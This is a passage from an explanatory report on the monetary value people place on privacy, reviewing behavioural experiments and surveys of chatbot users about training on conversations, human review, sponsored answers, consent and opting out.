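Outsiders can document how conversations get exposed, but the value of avoiding that exposure depends on the person whose conversations they are. Zou's survey respondents valued keeping their chats out of training at $2.97 a month, but none of them had to pay it. Tan, Sharif and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations*, note that it is difficult to learn people's real valuations from hypothetical questions. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which participants gain or lose money, or hand over real data, depending on what they choose. Most of these experiments are older than chatbots and concern shopping records, income or social media posts.

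### Why the starting point changes the price

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested whether people value privacy more when they already have it. Over three weekend days, research assistants at the entrances of two women's clothing stores in a Pittsburgh-area mall offered shoppers a gift card for completing a short survey. The survey was a decoy, and the researchers wanted to see which card each of the 349 women took home.

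Most of the women chose between an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card that would link purchases to the shopper's name. Some started with the anonymous card and others with the $12 card, and both groups could swap. The rest started with neither card and picked one, and the researchers varied which card they described first.

| What the shopper started with | Chose the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
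| The anonymous $10 card | 52.1% (37 of 71) |
| Neither card, anonymous one described first | 42.2% (35 of 83) |
| Neither card, identified one described first | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
| The identified $12 card | 9.7% (6 of 62) |

Women at a mall started with either a $10 anonymous card or a $12 card that linked their purchases to them, and each could swap her card for the other kind. A woman who gave up the anonymous card was selling her purchase records for $2, and one who made the opposite swap was paying $2 to keep them private. Both groups had the same two options, so standard economic theory predicts that the starting card should make no difference. But the women who started with the anonymous card were five times as likely to end up with it.

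When a separate group had to choose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one, 95.7% took the $12 card, which suggests that the women were attentive.

Across the two groups that started with neither card, 36% chose anonymity, which gives a rough neutral benchmark. Starting with the anonymous card raised that share by 16 percentage points, and starting with the identified card lowered it by 26.

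Acquisti and colleagues turned the shares into approximate prices by assuming that anonymity was worth $2 to everyone who chose it and nothing to everyone else. The average willingness to accept is about $1.04 and the average willingness to pay about $0.19, a ratio of roughly five and a half, compared with a usual ratio of about three for ordinary goods. The privacy ratio is rough because the experiment offered a single price and did not measure how much more than $2 the women who refused to sell would have wanted.

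The most common explanation of the gap is loss aversion, meaning that a loss bothers people more than an equal gain pleases them. A woman who starts with the anonymous card would lose privacy by switching, while a woman who starts with the $12 card would lose $2. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, suggested another explanation to the researchers. Sellers may name high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and buyers who care about privacy may still name low ones because they resent the suggestion that they have to pay for full privacy.

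### Buying privacy back and selling it

AI providers use both starting points. Developers on the unpaid Gemini API outside Europe start without privacy protection and must pay to get it, like the woman with the identified card, while OpenAI's API customers start with protection, like the woman with the anonymous card, and can give it up for free tokens.

Suppose a developer with a homework-help app would want at least $15 a month to share her users' traffic, but would pay no more than $3 a month to stop sharing it. If OpenAI offers her $8 worth of tokens a month to share the traffic, she declines and it stays private. If she uses the unpaid Gemini API and stopping the sharing costs $8 a month, she declines to pay and Google can use the traffic. Her data and preferences are the same in both cases, so the provider's default determines whether the traffic is shared.

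The fact that few people pay for privacy is weak evidence that few people want it. Acquisti and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less, sell it more readily and then feel they have even less. An AI company that trains on users' data by default could weaken demand for privacy in this way, then cite the weak demand to defend the default.

The comparison with gift cards is looser for ChatGPT, where turning training off is free. An aversion to losing money can't explain why a subscriber leaves it on. She may be content to share, may not have got round to changing the setting, or may not know it exists, whereas the women in the mall had a written description of the card in front of them.

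If loss aversion also applied to Anthropic's 2025 change of terms, existing Claude users should have been more likely than new users to turn training off. Both groups had the same switch, but only existing users had been protected under the old policy. Anthropic could test this prediction with its own records.

### Paying more at a shop that asks for less

Two early experiments tested whether shoppers would pay extra to a seller that treats their data better, and they reached opposite results.

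In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2007), 48 people in Pittsburgh bought a pack of batteries and a vibrator from real websites with their own credit cards. Each received $45 and kept what they didn't spend. They found sellers through a search engine the researchers had built, which listed the cheapest seller first. Buying from a seller with a high privacy rating cost about 3% to 5% more for the batteries and 7% to 10% more for the vibrator.

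One group saw a row of green boxes beside many of the sellers, rating each seller's privacy policy. A second group saw the same boxes but was told they rated the sites' accessibility for people with impaired vision. A third group saw no boxes. *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (INFORMS, 2011), the publisher's summary of the later journal article, gives the final results. Among participants who saw the privacy ratings, 47.4% bought their batteries from a high-privacy site, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no boxes. For the vibrator, the figures were 33.3% and 0%.

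On average, people who saw privacy ratings paid 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the vibrator than people who saw no boxes, a premium of about 4%. People who saw accessibility ratings paid almost the same as those who saw no boxes, so the premium came from the privacy information rather than the presence of boxes.

The experiment probably overstates what the general public would pay, because Tsai and colleagues left out the 12.5% of applicants who saw little risk in shopping online. It may understate how much a purchase's sensitivity matters. The premium was almost the same for both products, but six people refused to buy the vibrator and two more left the study because of it. The researchers replaced them, so the people with the strongest objections are missing from the comparison.

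For *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2010), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch invited 225 students in Berlin to buy a DVD from either of two branches of an online shop. Both branches required a name, postal address and email address. One also asked for monthly income and date of birth, and the other for favourite colour and year of birth. Students could also buy nothing, and 74 made a purchase. The buyers paid with their own money and received the DVDs, according to one of the researchers' description of the study on Light Blue Touchpaper, a University of Cambridge security blog.

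When the branch that asked about income was one euro cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When the prices were equal, 15 buyers chose it and 17 chose the other, so about half gave up their income details for no discount. Yet 95% of all participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

Some buyers did care about privacy. Of the 15 who gave their income at equal prices, eight said they were less willing to reveal it than their favourite colour, and all 13 who rated the shop's privacy practices were dissatisfied. Beresford and colleagues conclude that the students knew about the difference between the branches, so lack of awareness can't explain the result. But the researchers asked about satisfaction only after the purchase, and the question may have made some students think about what they had typed. With only 32 buyers at equal prices, the experiment also can't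 rule out a moderate preference for the more private branch.

Much of the difference in results probably comes from how visible privacy was. The Pittsburgh shoppers saw a privacy rating next to each price. The Berlin students had two order forms with slightly different questions, and nobody pointed out the difference. ChatGPT's list of plans is closer to the order forms because it shows prices and usage limits but no rating comparing how the plans treat conversations.

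Even when the choice was more direct, only a minority of buyers paid for privacy. In a European laboratory experiment reported by Threatpost (2012), 29% of buyers paid extra to avoid revealing their mobile phone number. A field experiment with more than 2,300 participants, which produced 139 transactions, showed the same pattern.

### Small rewards and small obstacles

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026, first version 2017), Athey, Catalini and colleagues studied thousands of MIT students choosing a digital wallet for a campus currency experiment, and compared what the students said about privacy with what they then did. Economists call the gap between the two the privacy paradox. Part of it may exist because people don't know what happens to their data.

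The students easily gave up private data for convenience or a small incentive. The wallets appeared in a random order, and that order affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences. Reassuring information unrelated to the risk also made students less careful.

More information about the trade-offs did not bring the students' choices closer to what they had said they wanted. The students received a different kind of help from the shoppers in the Pittsburgh experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The shoppers could compare sellers at a glance using a row of boxes beside each price, but the students still had to work out which option suited them, even with the trade-offs explained.

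One of the main findings is that a small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The students received the reward while their friends lost privacy, so this is weak evidence of how much the students valued their own privacy. It is better evidence of how a data externality works. The students were in a similar position to a developer whom OpenAI offers free tokens for sharing what her app's users write.

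### Disliking disclosure and fearing its consequences

People can have two reasons to protect their data, and an experiment that measures one price combines them. Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, separates the intrinsic preference, a dislike of being known whatever the consequences, from the instrumental preference, a fear of a particular consequence such as a higher price.

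A man who has told a chatbot about his gambling may hate the thought of a contractor reading the conversation, and he may also worry that a lender will find out. Removing his name before the contractor sees the chat deals with the second worry but may do little about the first.

People may value privacy instrumentally, to avoid harm, or intrinsically, because they dislike being observed, and the distinction affects which promises are worth money. A guarantee that advertisers receive only totals addresses just the first concern, while private inference, which stops the provider from reading the chat at all, addresses both. If most of the value is instrumental, people should care less about privacy as evidence builds up that leaks rarely cause harm, though any intrinsic dislike of being observed would remain.

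People may also object to someone else profiting from their data. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* finds that people become more reluctant to share when they know the recipient will make money by passing the data on. Worry about more parties getting access doesn't explain the reluctance. A ChatGPT user could therefore object to training because OpenAI earns money from her chats, even if she were sure that no person would read them.

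### Known and unknown odds of a leak

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to separate the dislike of a data leak from its cost. The 610 participants, recruited online, earned coins worth two cents each on top of a base payment of $3.25.

Each participant chose between two product baskets on a simulated shopping site. The standard basket earned 20 coins. The basket personalised by an AI system earned 35 coins but required the participant to submit three pieces of personal data. If the data leaked, a pricing algorithm would raise the participant's price in a later purchase by 30 coins.

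The researchers varied what participants knew about the odds of a leak and which data could leak. Half of the participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, and the other half knew only that it lay between 10% and 50%. Some participants risked a leak of preference data, such as how patient or generous they were, and others risked a leak of their age, gender and income range. A neutral group submitted the same demographic data but, instead of a possible leak, faced a lottery that might charge them the same 30 coins with the same odds. Since the money is the same, any difference between the neutral group and the others reflects how people feel about leaks.

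At a 30% risk, the AI basket is worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard basket. At a 50% risk, it is worth 35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins, the same as the standard basket. Someone who cared only about average winnings would therefore prefer the AI basket unless she assumed the worst odds, a 50% risk.

| What could cost the participant 30 coins | Chose the AI basket, chance known to be 30% | Chose the AI basket, chance between 10% and 50% |
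|---|---|---|
| A random surcharge (neutral group) | About 50% | 56% |
| A leak of preference data | About 50% | 42% |
| A leak of demographic data | About 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak discouraged many participants from using the AI when they didn't know the odds, but made no difference when they did. A general dislike of unknown odds can't fully explain this, because the neutral group faced the same uncertainty and was no less likely to use the AI.

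Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the odds of a leak assume they are close to the worst case. At a 50% chance of a leak, the AI basket has no financial advantage, so even a slight dislike of leaks is enough to make people reject it. At 30%, that dislike must be worth at least 6 coins, or 12 cents. Participants threatened with a leak also said they would feel more betrayed by it than the neutral group said they would by losing the lottery.

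The result for demographic data is fairly strong. The result for preference data is borderline, and part of that gap exists because the neutral group used the AI slightly more when the odds were unknown. The experiment had about 100 people in each of its six groups, too few to show reliably whether demographic data worries people more than preference data does.

AI providers don't publish the probability that a conversation will leak or that a model will repeat it, so users choose without knowing the risk. The experiment suggests that some people who avoid AI tools over privacy would use them if they had a believable estimate of that risk, even a fairly high one. But the worst outcome in the experiment was losing 60 cents to an algorithm, and people may react differently to a leak that reaches their employer.

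### Bidding for a privacy label

The same participants could then bid for a privacy label that removed the risk of a leak in a second round, which had a new shop and a new AI system. The bidding followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which economists use to get people to bid what an item is worth to them. A participant bids any amount from 0 to 30 coins, and the computer draws a random price from the same range. If the bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the label at that price. Otherwise, she pays nothing and gets no label.

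Bidding the true value is the best strategy because the bid determines whether she buys, but not how much she pays. Suppose the label is worth 12 coins to her. Bidding 12 avoids two mistakes. If she bids 20 and the computer draws 16, she pays 16 coins for something worth 12. If she bids 5 and the computer draws 9, she misses a chance to gain 3 coins.

The label is worth at most 15 coins, because the AI basket earns 35 and a participant can always earn 20 from the standard basket. People who had turned down the AI in the first round should bid 15. People who had used it should bid less, since they had shown they would accept the risk. Someone who knew the chance of a leak was 30% and cared only about their earnings should bid 9.

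Participants who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 for those who had not. The overall average was close to 15. Erlei and colleagues take this as evidence that people will pay for certainty about privacy and that sellers could profit from offering it.

The bids are weaker evidence for that than they look. They hardly differed between the groups, even though the neutral group was bidding to avoid a lottery that had nothing to do with privacy, so people seem to have been paying to avoid any uncertain charge. The researchers also set the top of the range at twice the theoretical value, which put the right answer, 15, exactly in the middle. Participants who didn't understand the task and bid at random would also have averaged 15.

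How people revised their bids is more informative. After the first bid, participants learned whether their data had leaked and could change their offer. They raised their bids by an average of 3.65 coins if their preference data had leaked and by 2.86 if their demographic data had. Those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. An actual leak therefore made people value protection more than an equal financial loss did, though only by about seven cents.

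### Selling social media data

In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) examined privacy from the seller's side. They gave users of the social network X a scenario to read and studied how willing the users were to share their X data with university researchers. They conclude that a data marketplace, where people can sell their data, can make users more willing to share it at low prices.

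The consent form warned that some information in the study might not reflect reality, so some participants may have suspected that they would never have to hand anything over. The results are therefore stronger evidence of how people value privacy than survey answers, but weaker than actual sales.

The participants were also unusual because they came from Prolific, a website where people earn money by taking part in studies, and were used to giving researchers personal information for small sums. University researchers, whom many people probably trust more than a company, would have received the data. Much of what people post on X is public, so a low price for it is weak evidence of what they would want for their conversations with a chatbot.

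### What carries over to AI subscriptions

People in these experiments paid small sums once, whereas subscribers pay every month. The Pittsburgh shoppers paid about 4% extra for privacy, which would be 80 cents a month on a $20 subscription. A Go subscriber who wants to stop seeing ads in ChatGPT has to pay $12 more a month for Plus, and Confer's encrypted chatbot cost 75% more than Plus in January 2026. These experiments don't show how many people would pay premiums of that size.

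The data was also less intimate than many chats, since a list of shops or a monthly income reveals less about a person than a year of conversations about a failing marriage. But people can keep delicate subjects away from a service they don't trust, just as the women in the mall could have saved an identified card for groceries. The little evidence on this suggests that they don't always do so. All eight gift-card purchases recorded at the lingerie shop Victoria's Secret were on identified cards.

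Critics can also argue that prices that change with the starting card or the order of a list don't measure a stable preference. Acquisti and colleagues conclude that such choices cannot justify the claim that people don't care about privacy.

Defenders of the experiments can reply that behaviour was consistent in some respects. Even among the women who started with the anonymous card, 48% sold their privacy for $2. In Berlin, 39 of 42 buyers gave their income details to save one euro. If most people valued this kind of data at hundreds of dollars, changing the starting point should not have produced these results. A minority also protected their data even when it cost them something, from 10% of the women who started with the identified card to 29% of the buyers in the European experiment.

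This reply is convincing as a prediction. An AI company that sets a default and charges for an exception can expect most customers to accept the default, and the experiments suggest that this would hold across many kinds of data. The reply is less convincing as a measure of how much people lose when they accept. People may put a low price on their privacy because they have a bad starting point, or because they believe refusing would protect little when other people's data reveals the same information, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

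*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, asked participants to bid real money for weekly subscriptions to four assistants. Its instructions explained why honest bids were best, and two questions checked that participants had understood. The study was not about privacy, but researchers could use the same procedure for a more direct test of what people pay for it. They could sell one assistant on two sets of terms, one that allows training on conversations and one that does not. If they gave half of the participants the private version first and the other half the version that allows training, they could measure both what people would pay for the protection and what they would accept to give it up.

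## What chatbot users say privacy is worth

None of those experiments measured the monetary value people place on keeping a chatbot conversation private. The available figures come from surveys about hypothetical offers. The most detailed survey is Zou's choice experiment with 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the previous month. Zou, who works at a company called Profound, recruited them through Prolific in June 2026 and weighted the answers by age and education to match American AI users.

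### Pricing three features

Each respondent made six choices, each between two hypothetical plans, with the option to pick neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou tied the choices to tasks of varying sensitivity that the respondent already used AI for.

Zou varied the price and the features independently, so the choices show how much extra people accept to avoid each feature. To turn the choices into dollars, Zou used a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between options. It gives every plan a score:

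score = (b₁ × human review) + (b₂ × training) + (b₃ × sponsored answers) + (b₄ × price)

Each feature counts as 1 if the plan has it and 0 if not, and the price is in dollars a month. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B depends on the two scores:

chance of A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Zou estimated the four b values that best fit people's choices. Dividing a feature's b value by the b value for price converts the feature's value to dollars. If training lowers a plan's score as much as a $2.97 increase in the monthly price does, avoiding training is worth $2.97 a month.

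| Feature the user avoids | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% of choices |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same | 16% of choices |
| Training | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% of choices |

Price was the main reason for the other 38%. The values also rise with users' concern about how their data is used. The most concerned users value avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at almost $7. Zou gives no margins of error for the dollar values, so small differences may mean little, but the gap between human review and training is nearly fourfold.

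Zou suggests that people worry more about an employer, a contractor or a government official reading their words than about a model learning from them. If respondents were picturing their employer, $11.20 probably overstates what they would pay to stop OpenAI's contractors, who don't see usernames, from reading their chats.

The figure for sponsored answers is harder to interpret as a price for privacy. The plans said whether answers contained sponsored content, but not whether the company used people's chats to choose it. A privacy objection should grow with the sensitivity of the task, and this one didn't. People may find ads annoying, or doubt the answers that come with them. New England Public Media (2026) interviewed a user, Womer, who likes OpenAI for booking holidays but worries that AI companies could skew their models to favour advertisers. She researches products such as red light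 face masks with her subscription to Kagi, a search and AI service that promotes its privacy standards. OpenAI says ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

### From dollars to customers

Zou's results also allow a rough estimate of how many people would choose a more private plan at a given price. When two plans are equally attractive, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a small change in one plan's score changes its chance by about a quarter as much. Zou reports that an extra dollar a month lowers the chance by about one percentage point (0.01), so each dollar lowers the plan's score by about 0.04.

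Suppose two plans are identical except that one doesn't train on users' data and costs $5 more. The more expensive plan's score is lower by 0.04 × ($5 − $2.97), or about 0.08, so about 48% of people would pick it. If it cost $20 more, its score would be lower by about 0.68 and 34% would pick it.

A third of customers paying $20 extra to avoid training would be a large market, but the same formula also gives the share who would pay more for nothing:

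| Extra price per month | Share picking the plan if it avoids training | Share picking it if it offers nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 53% | 50% |
| $5 | 48% | 45% |
| $20 | 34% | 31% |

It is unrealistic to expect 31% of customers to pay $20 a month for no benefit. The formula allows for choices that the price and the three features don't explain, including careless ones, which may be common in an online survey. Avoiding training adds only about three percentage points to the predicted share at any of these prices. Careless answers distort the dollar values less, because they weaken the effects of price and features alike, and much of the distortion cancels when Zou divides one effect by the other.

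Another reason these shares are not market forecasts is that nobody had to pay. Only 18% of Zou's respondents said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

The second is that Zou left the "neither" answers out of the estimate, so the values describe only people who would take one of the two plans. A real customer could keep a free plan, turn training off at no cost, or stop using AI for that purpose. When survey respondents declined to use AI, their most common reason was concern about their data for personal advice, and cost for coding and work. Leaving out people who refuse both plans could therefore remove some of those who care most about privacy and some of those least willing to pay, and these two omissions would push the estimate in opposite directions.

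Privacy may affect whether some people use AI at all more than how much they pay for it. In Erlei and colleagues' shopping experiment, 80% of participants who got the privacy label used the AI in the second round, compared with 43% of those who did not. Part of this gap comes from selection, since people who bid more for the label were more likely to get it.

### What an average hides

Very different groups of customers can have the same average of about $3. If every customer valued protection from training at $3, a company charging $5 for it would sell none. If one in ten valued it at $30 and the rest at nothing, the company could sell it to a tenth of its customers for almost $30.

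In Zou's results, training and sponsored answers were each the main reason for 16% of choices, although people on average would pay more than twice as much to avoid sponsored answers. This may be because a minority minds training a great deal while most people hardly mind it. Letting the model's b values differ from person to person could test this.

The difference matters for policy as well as pricing. A regulator who multiplied $2.97 by the number of users would estimate a total monthly loss that is modest per person. That estimate would not capture the harm to a user who would be seriously hurt by training on her chats about an abusive partner.

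### A $200 plan in exchange for data

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users whether they would give a chatbot access to their data in return for a premium subscription valued at $200 a month, or for more personalised replies. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 as neutral.

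| Data the chatbot would get | For a $200-a-month plan | For more personalised replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 61 | 63 |
| Search history | 37 | 35 |
| Access to their device | 27 | 21 |
| Email | 25 | 17 |

Tran and colleagues write in their abstract that respondents "uniformly rejected" sharing search history, emails and device access, even for premium features worth $200. The paper also reports that respondents were mildly willing to trade their chat history, the data that matters most here, but the abstract leaves this out.

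Answers also varied too much for "uniformly" to be accurate. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from the average, was 32 to 34 points for all four kinds of data in the premium offer. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have given about 29. Many respondents must therefore have answered near one end of the scale or the other, including on chat history, where the average was mild but some people firmly refused.

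The same respondents rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than email, yet they were far more willing to trade away their chats. This is probably because the chatbot company already has the chats, so handing them over changes less than opening an inbox would. Respondents also tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, rating that statement 40 out of 100, so some may have felt they were being offered a subscription for privacy they had already lost.

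The $200 is the price of the plan, not its value to respondents. About 72% had free accounts and only 2% subscribed to ChatGPT Pro, so most had shown no wish to buy a similar plan. This may be why the offer did little better than personalised replies. Tran and colleagues conclude that $200 in value is not enough to buy unrestricted access to people's data for AI agents, but they did not offer $200 in cash. They also added these questions after preregistering the study, so the results deserve less weight than those of a preregistered test.

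### Training compared with other uses

Other studies support Zou's finding that training is not what people object to most. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026), in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, asked 157 people to judge descriptions of research projects that would collect chatbot conversations. People were more willing to take part if the project would use the data to train or personalise models, if the data was anonymous, and if the project asked for explicit consent. They were less willing if it kept the data longer or gave more people access.

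Willingness was higher still in Switzerland. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) had 205 residents question a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives, then asked them to donate the anonymised conversation to train an open-source Swiss model. Although political views are sensitive data under Swiss law, 91.7% agreed. Neither a clear label describing how the data would be used nor a dashboard of detailed controls changed that rate, which was already too high to rise much. People who got the dashboard did, however, use it to limit the use of their data. In written comments, participants said they wanted to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research.

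These results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT's users would accept, because the Swiss participants gave a public project one conversation, which they had held for a study. The training setting in a consumer chatbot covers whatever the user types while it is on, and the company profits. But the Swiss result is evidence against the idea that people object to training in itself. Much of the objection may be to who benefits and to not being asked.

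Tran and colleagues found less evidence that the purpose matters. They showed each respondent 30 scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations, and varied the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards. Respondents rated training future models no less acceptable than improving users' experience, and a technology company no less acceptable than a hospital. Only the safeguards made a detectable difference, and it was small. Collecting data without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Even a scenario with advance consent, anonymised chats and personal details removed averaged only about 41.

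Respondents may have missed some of the differences between scenarios. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made people spend at least five seconds on each scenario, but this noticeably lengthened the survey and participants liked it less, so the researchers dropped the rule. Some people had presumably been spending less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven changing details, so the absence of an effect is weak evidence that people don't care who gets their chats. The low ratings still show that people who would mildly agree to let a chatbot use their history in return for a benefit disapprove of having it passed to a third party with nothing in return.

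### Why people pay for AI

Surveys of subscribers show how privacy ranks against everything else a paid plan offers. The German digital industry association Bitkom (2026) had 1,003 people interviewed by telephone, of whom 579 used AI and 78 paid for it. The payers could give several reasons:

| Reason for paying | Share of payers |
|---|---|
| More capable models | 67% |
| Better results | 55% |
| Greater technical stability | 51% |
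| More features | 40% |
| Better data protection | 38% |
| Fewer or no usage limits | 36% |
| Customer support | 33% |
| Speed | 30% |
| No advertising | 22% |

In Bitkom's survey, 38% of the 78 paying users gave better data protection as a reason for paying. With so few payers, the true share could plausibly be from about 27% to 49%. Bitkom did not ask which reason mattered most, so some of the 38% may have seen better protection as a bonus. Since 13% of AI users paid, roughly 5% of all AI users were paying partly for data protection.

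The low figure for advertising may be out of date, because the interviews took place in February and March 2026, when OpenAI had only just begun testing ads in the United States. In Bitkom's press release on the survey, *Zahlungsbereitschaft für KI hat sich erhöht* (2026), the association's president, Ralf Wintergerst, argues that European companies could win paying customers through data protection and trust. The survey gives that some support, but data protection came well behind model quality. A European company that offered data protection with a weaker model would be asking customers to give up their main reason for paying.

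People can strongly want privacy and still not think of an AI subscription as the way to get it. Those who don't pay rarely seem to be holding out for better privacy. Fineberg, Hupfer and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US consumers for the consulting firm Deloitte in the second quarter of 2025. Among AI users who did not pay, half said their main reason was that free tools were good enough, 20% said they did not use the tools often enough, and 17% cited the price. Yet improved security and privacy ranked first among the innovations people most wanted in their devices, and more than half would not share financial, communication or biometric data at all, even for better digital experiences.

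### Whether $3 a month justifies the price gaps

The price differences between consumer plans are much larger than $3, but they can't be a charge for protection from training, since cheaper and more expensive plans usually have the same training default. If OpenAI removed ChatGPT's free opt-out and charged $12 for the protection instead, the average user would value it at about a quarter of that price.

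The value users place on avoiding ads comes closer to covering an actual price gap, the $12 between ChatGPT Go and Plus. Zou's respondents valued ad-free answers at $6.46, so the extra usage that comes with Plus would have to be worth at least $5.54 to cover the rest. That is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT every day, but less so for someone who already has more messages than she needs.

People would pay most to avoid human review, but consumer subscriptions don't usually offer that protection. Confer does, for $15 a month more than ChatGPT Plus. Adding Zou's values for avoiding human review and avoiding training gives $14.17 for the average user, $11.87 for non-sensitive tasks and $19.59 for highly sensitive ones. On those figures, the extra cost would be worth it mainly for people who discuss sensitive matters. This assumes that Confer is otherwise as good as ChatGPT, and that people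 already protected from human review would still care as much about training.

If a user's conversations are worth $1 a month to a company, it could sell the average user protection from training for $2 a month and both would gain. If the conversations are worth $8, as in the versioning example, the average user would not pay enough to make up for the lost data, and only the minority with strong privacy preferences would buy.

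Even a reliable figure of $2.97 would not show what companies owe people who already had protection. Zou's respondents had no protection to lose, unlike the women in the mall who started with the anonymous card. A Claude user whose chats were off limits until Anthropic changed its terms in 2025 might have demanded well over $3 a month to give up that protection, and Anthropic offered no payment.

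## Whether users understand what they agree to

Zou's respondents could see whether each hypothetical plan trained on their conversations, but customers choosing a real plan usually have to look this up. About 60% of Zou's respondents did not know whether their own assistant trained on their chats. People who don't know about a trade have not meaningfully accepted it, even if they ticked a box.

### Four conditions for consent

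Good consent is informed, freely given, specific to a particular use, and revocable. European data protection law sets similar conditions, and chatbot defaults meet some of them better than others.

ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot users can refuse training without giving anything up, but users of the Gemini app, or of the unpaid Gemini API outside Europe, cannot. ChatGPT used to be more like the Gemini app, because a single setting controlled both chat history and training. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025), a study of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, quotes a new Plus subscriber who could not use the code interpreter without keeping chat history on, and so could not analyse sensitive data with it. OpenAI has since given chat history and training separate settings.

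Consent to training is rarely specific. The same switch covers a request for a pasta recipe and a conversation about a miscarriage. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat comes closest to a separate choice for each conversation, but the user has to think of it before typing. Claude's switch also sets the retention period, and at several companies a thumbs-up can override an earlier refusal to allow training. The Swiss participants who used their dashboard of settings showed that some people want finer control.

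Whether consent is informed depends on whether people see the notice when they can act on it. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) cites research that classifies the relationship between privacy notices and privacy choices as decoupled, integrated or mediated. ChatGPT's notices and choices are mostly decoupled, since the explanation is on a help page and the switch is in a settings menu. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up integrated them by putting the new terms and the switch on one screen, but the switch was on by default.

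### Why an opt-out does not undo training

Revocability is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a man leaves training on for a year, tells a chatbot a great deal about his custody dispute, and then turns the setting off.

If the provider has already trained a model on those chats, the training has changed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. Each passage of training text shifts many of the weights by tiny amounts, and later passages shift the same weights again. The finished model therefore has no separate entry for the custody dispute that an engineer could find and remove. Deleting the transcript from the provider's servers does not change the weights.

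The provider could remove the influence of his chats by training a new model from scratch without them. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hoovered up as a data point* that doing this for every deletion request would take an infeasible amount of computing. Researchers are developing an alternative called machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Malki and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable on large language models and often assume that private information comes in easily removable pieces. That assumption fits a phone number better than a long account of a family quarrel. Malki and colleagues knew of no company using unlearning widely for language models.

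An opt-out mostly protects future conversations. A Claude user can delete a chat before Anthropic trains on it, but can't remove it from the training afterwards. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, including when they withdraw consent. Malki and colleagues describe trained models as a challenge for companies that must honour this right.

Consent can be valid even when it is irreversible. Someone who publishes a memoir can't make readers forget it, but she knows that when she signs the contract. The same reasoning would justify training on chats if users knew that they couldn't withdraw what a model had learned.

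### What users know

Many users misunderstand what opting out of training does. Malki and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly, recruiting them without mentioning privacy. They showed participants a mock-up of a settings screen and asked what turning off training would do. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the company would not train on future chats but that the model would keep what it had learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose what it had learned from them, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data.

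The 54% probably overstates what people knew beforehand. Some participants must have guessed among the three answers, and the researchers had given everyone a simple definition of training because people in an early trial of the survey had not known what the term meant. Almost half also expected that deleting their chats would remove the data from the model immediately or within a few days.

| What a user would need to know | Share who knew | Survey |
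|---|---|---|
| AI companies may train on users' chats | 76% had heard of this | Malki and colleagues |
| Whether their own assistant does so | About 40% | Zou |
| They can opt out of training | 29% | Malki and colleagues |
| The company's staff may read chats | 40% had heard of this | Malki and colleagues |
| Opting out does not remove what a model has learned | 54% | Malki and colleagues |

The first two rows are compatible because many people know that AI companies train on chats, but fewer know what their own accounts allow. They would need to know the latter in order to act.

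Users seem aware that they are poorly informed. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports a survey of 267 US chatbot users, who rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.30 for feeling well informed about data handling before starting to use a chatbot, and 2.38 for reading the privacy policy or terms of service. The researchers found participants through social media and their own contacts, and most participants had a university degree, so the general public is unlikely to be much better informed.

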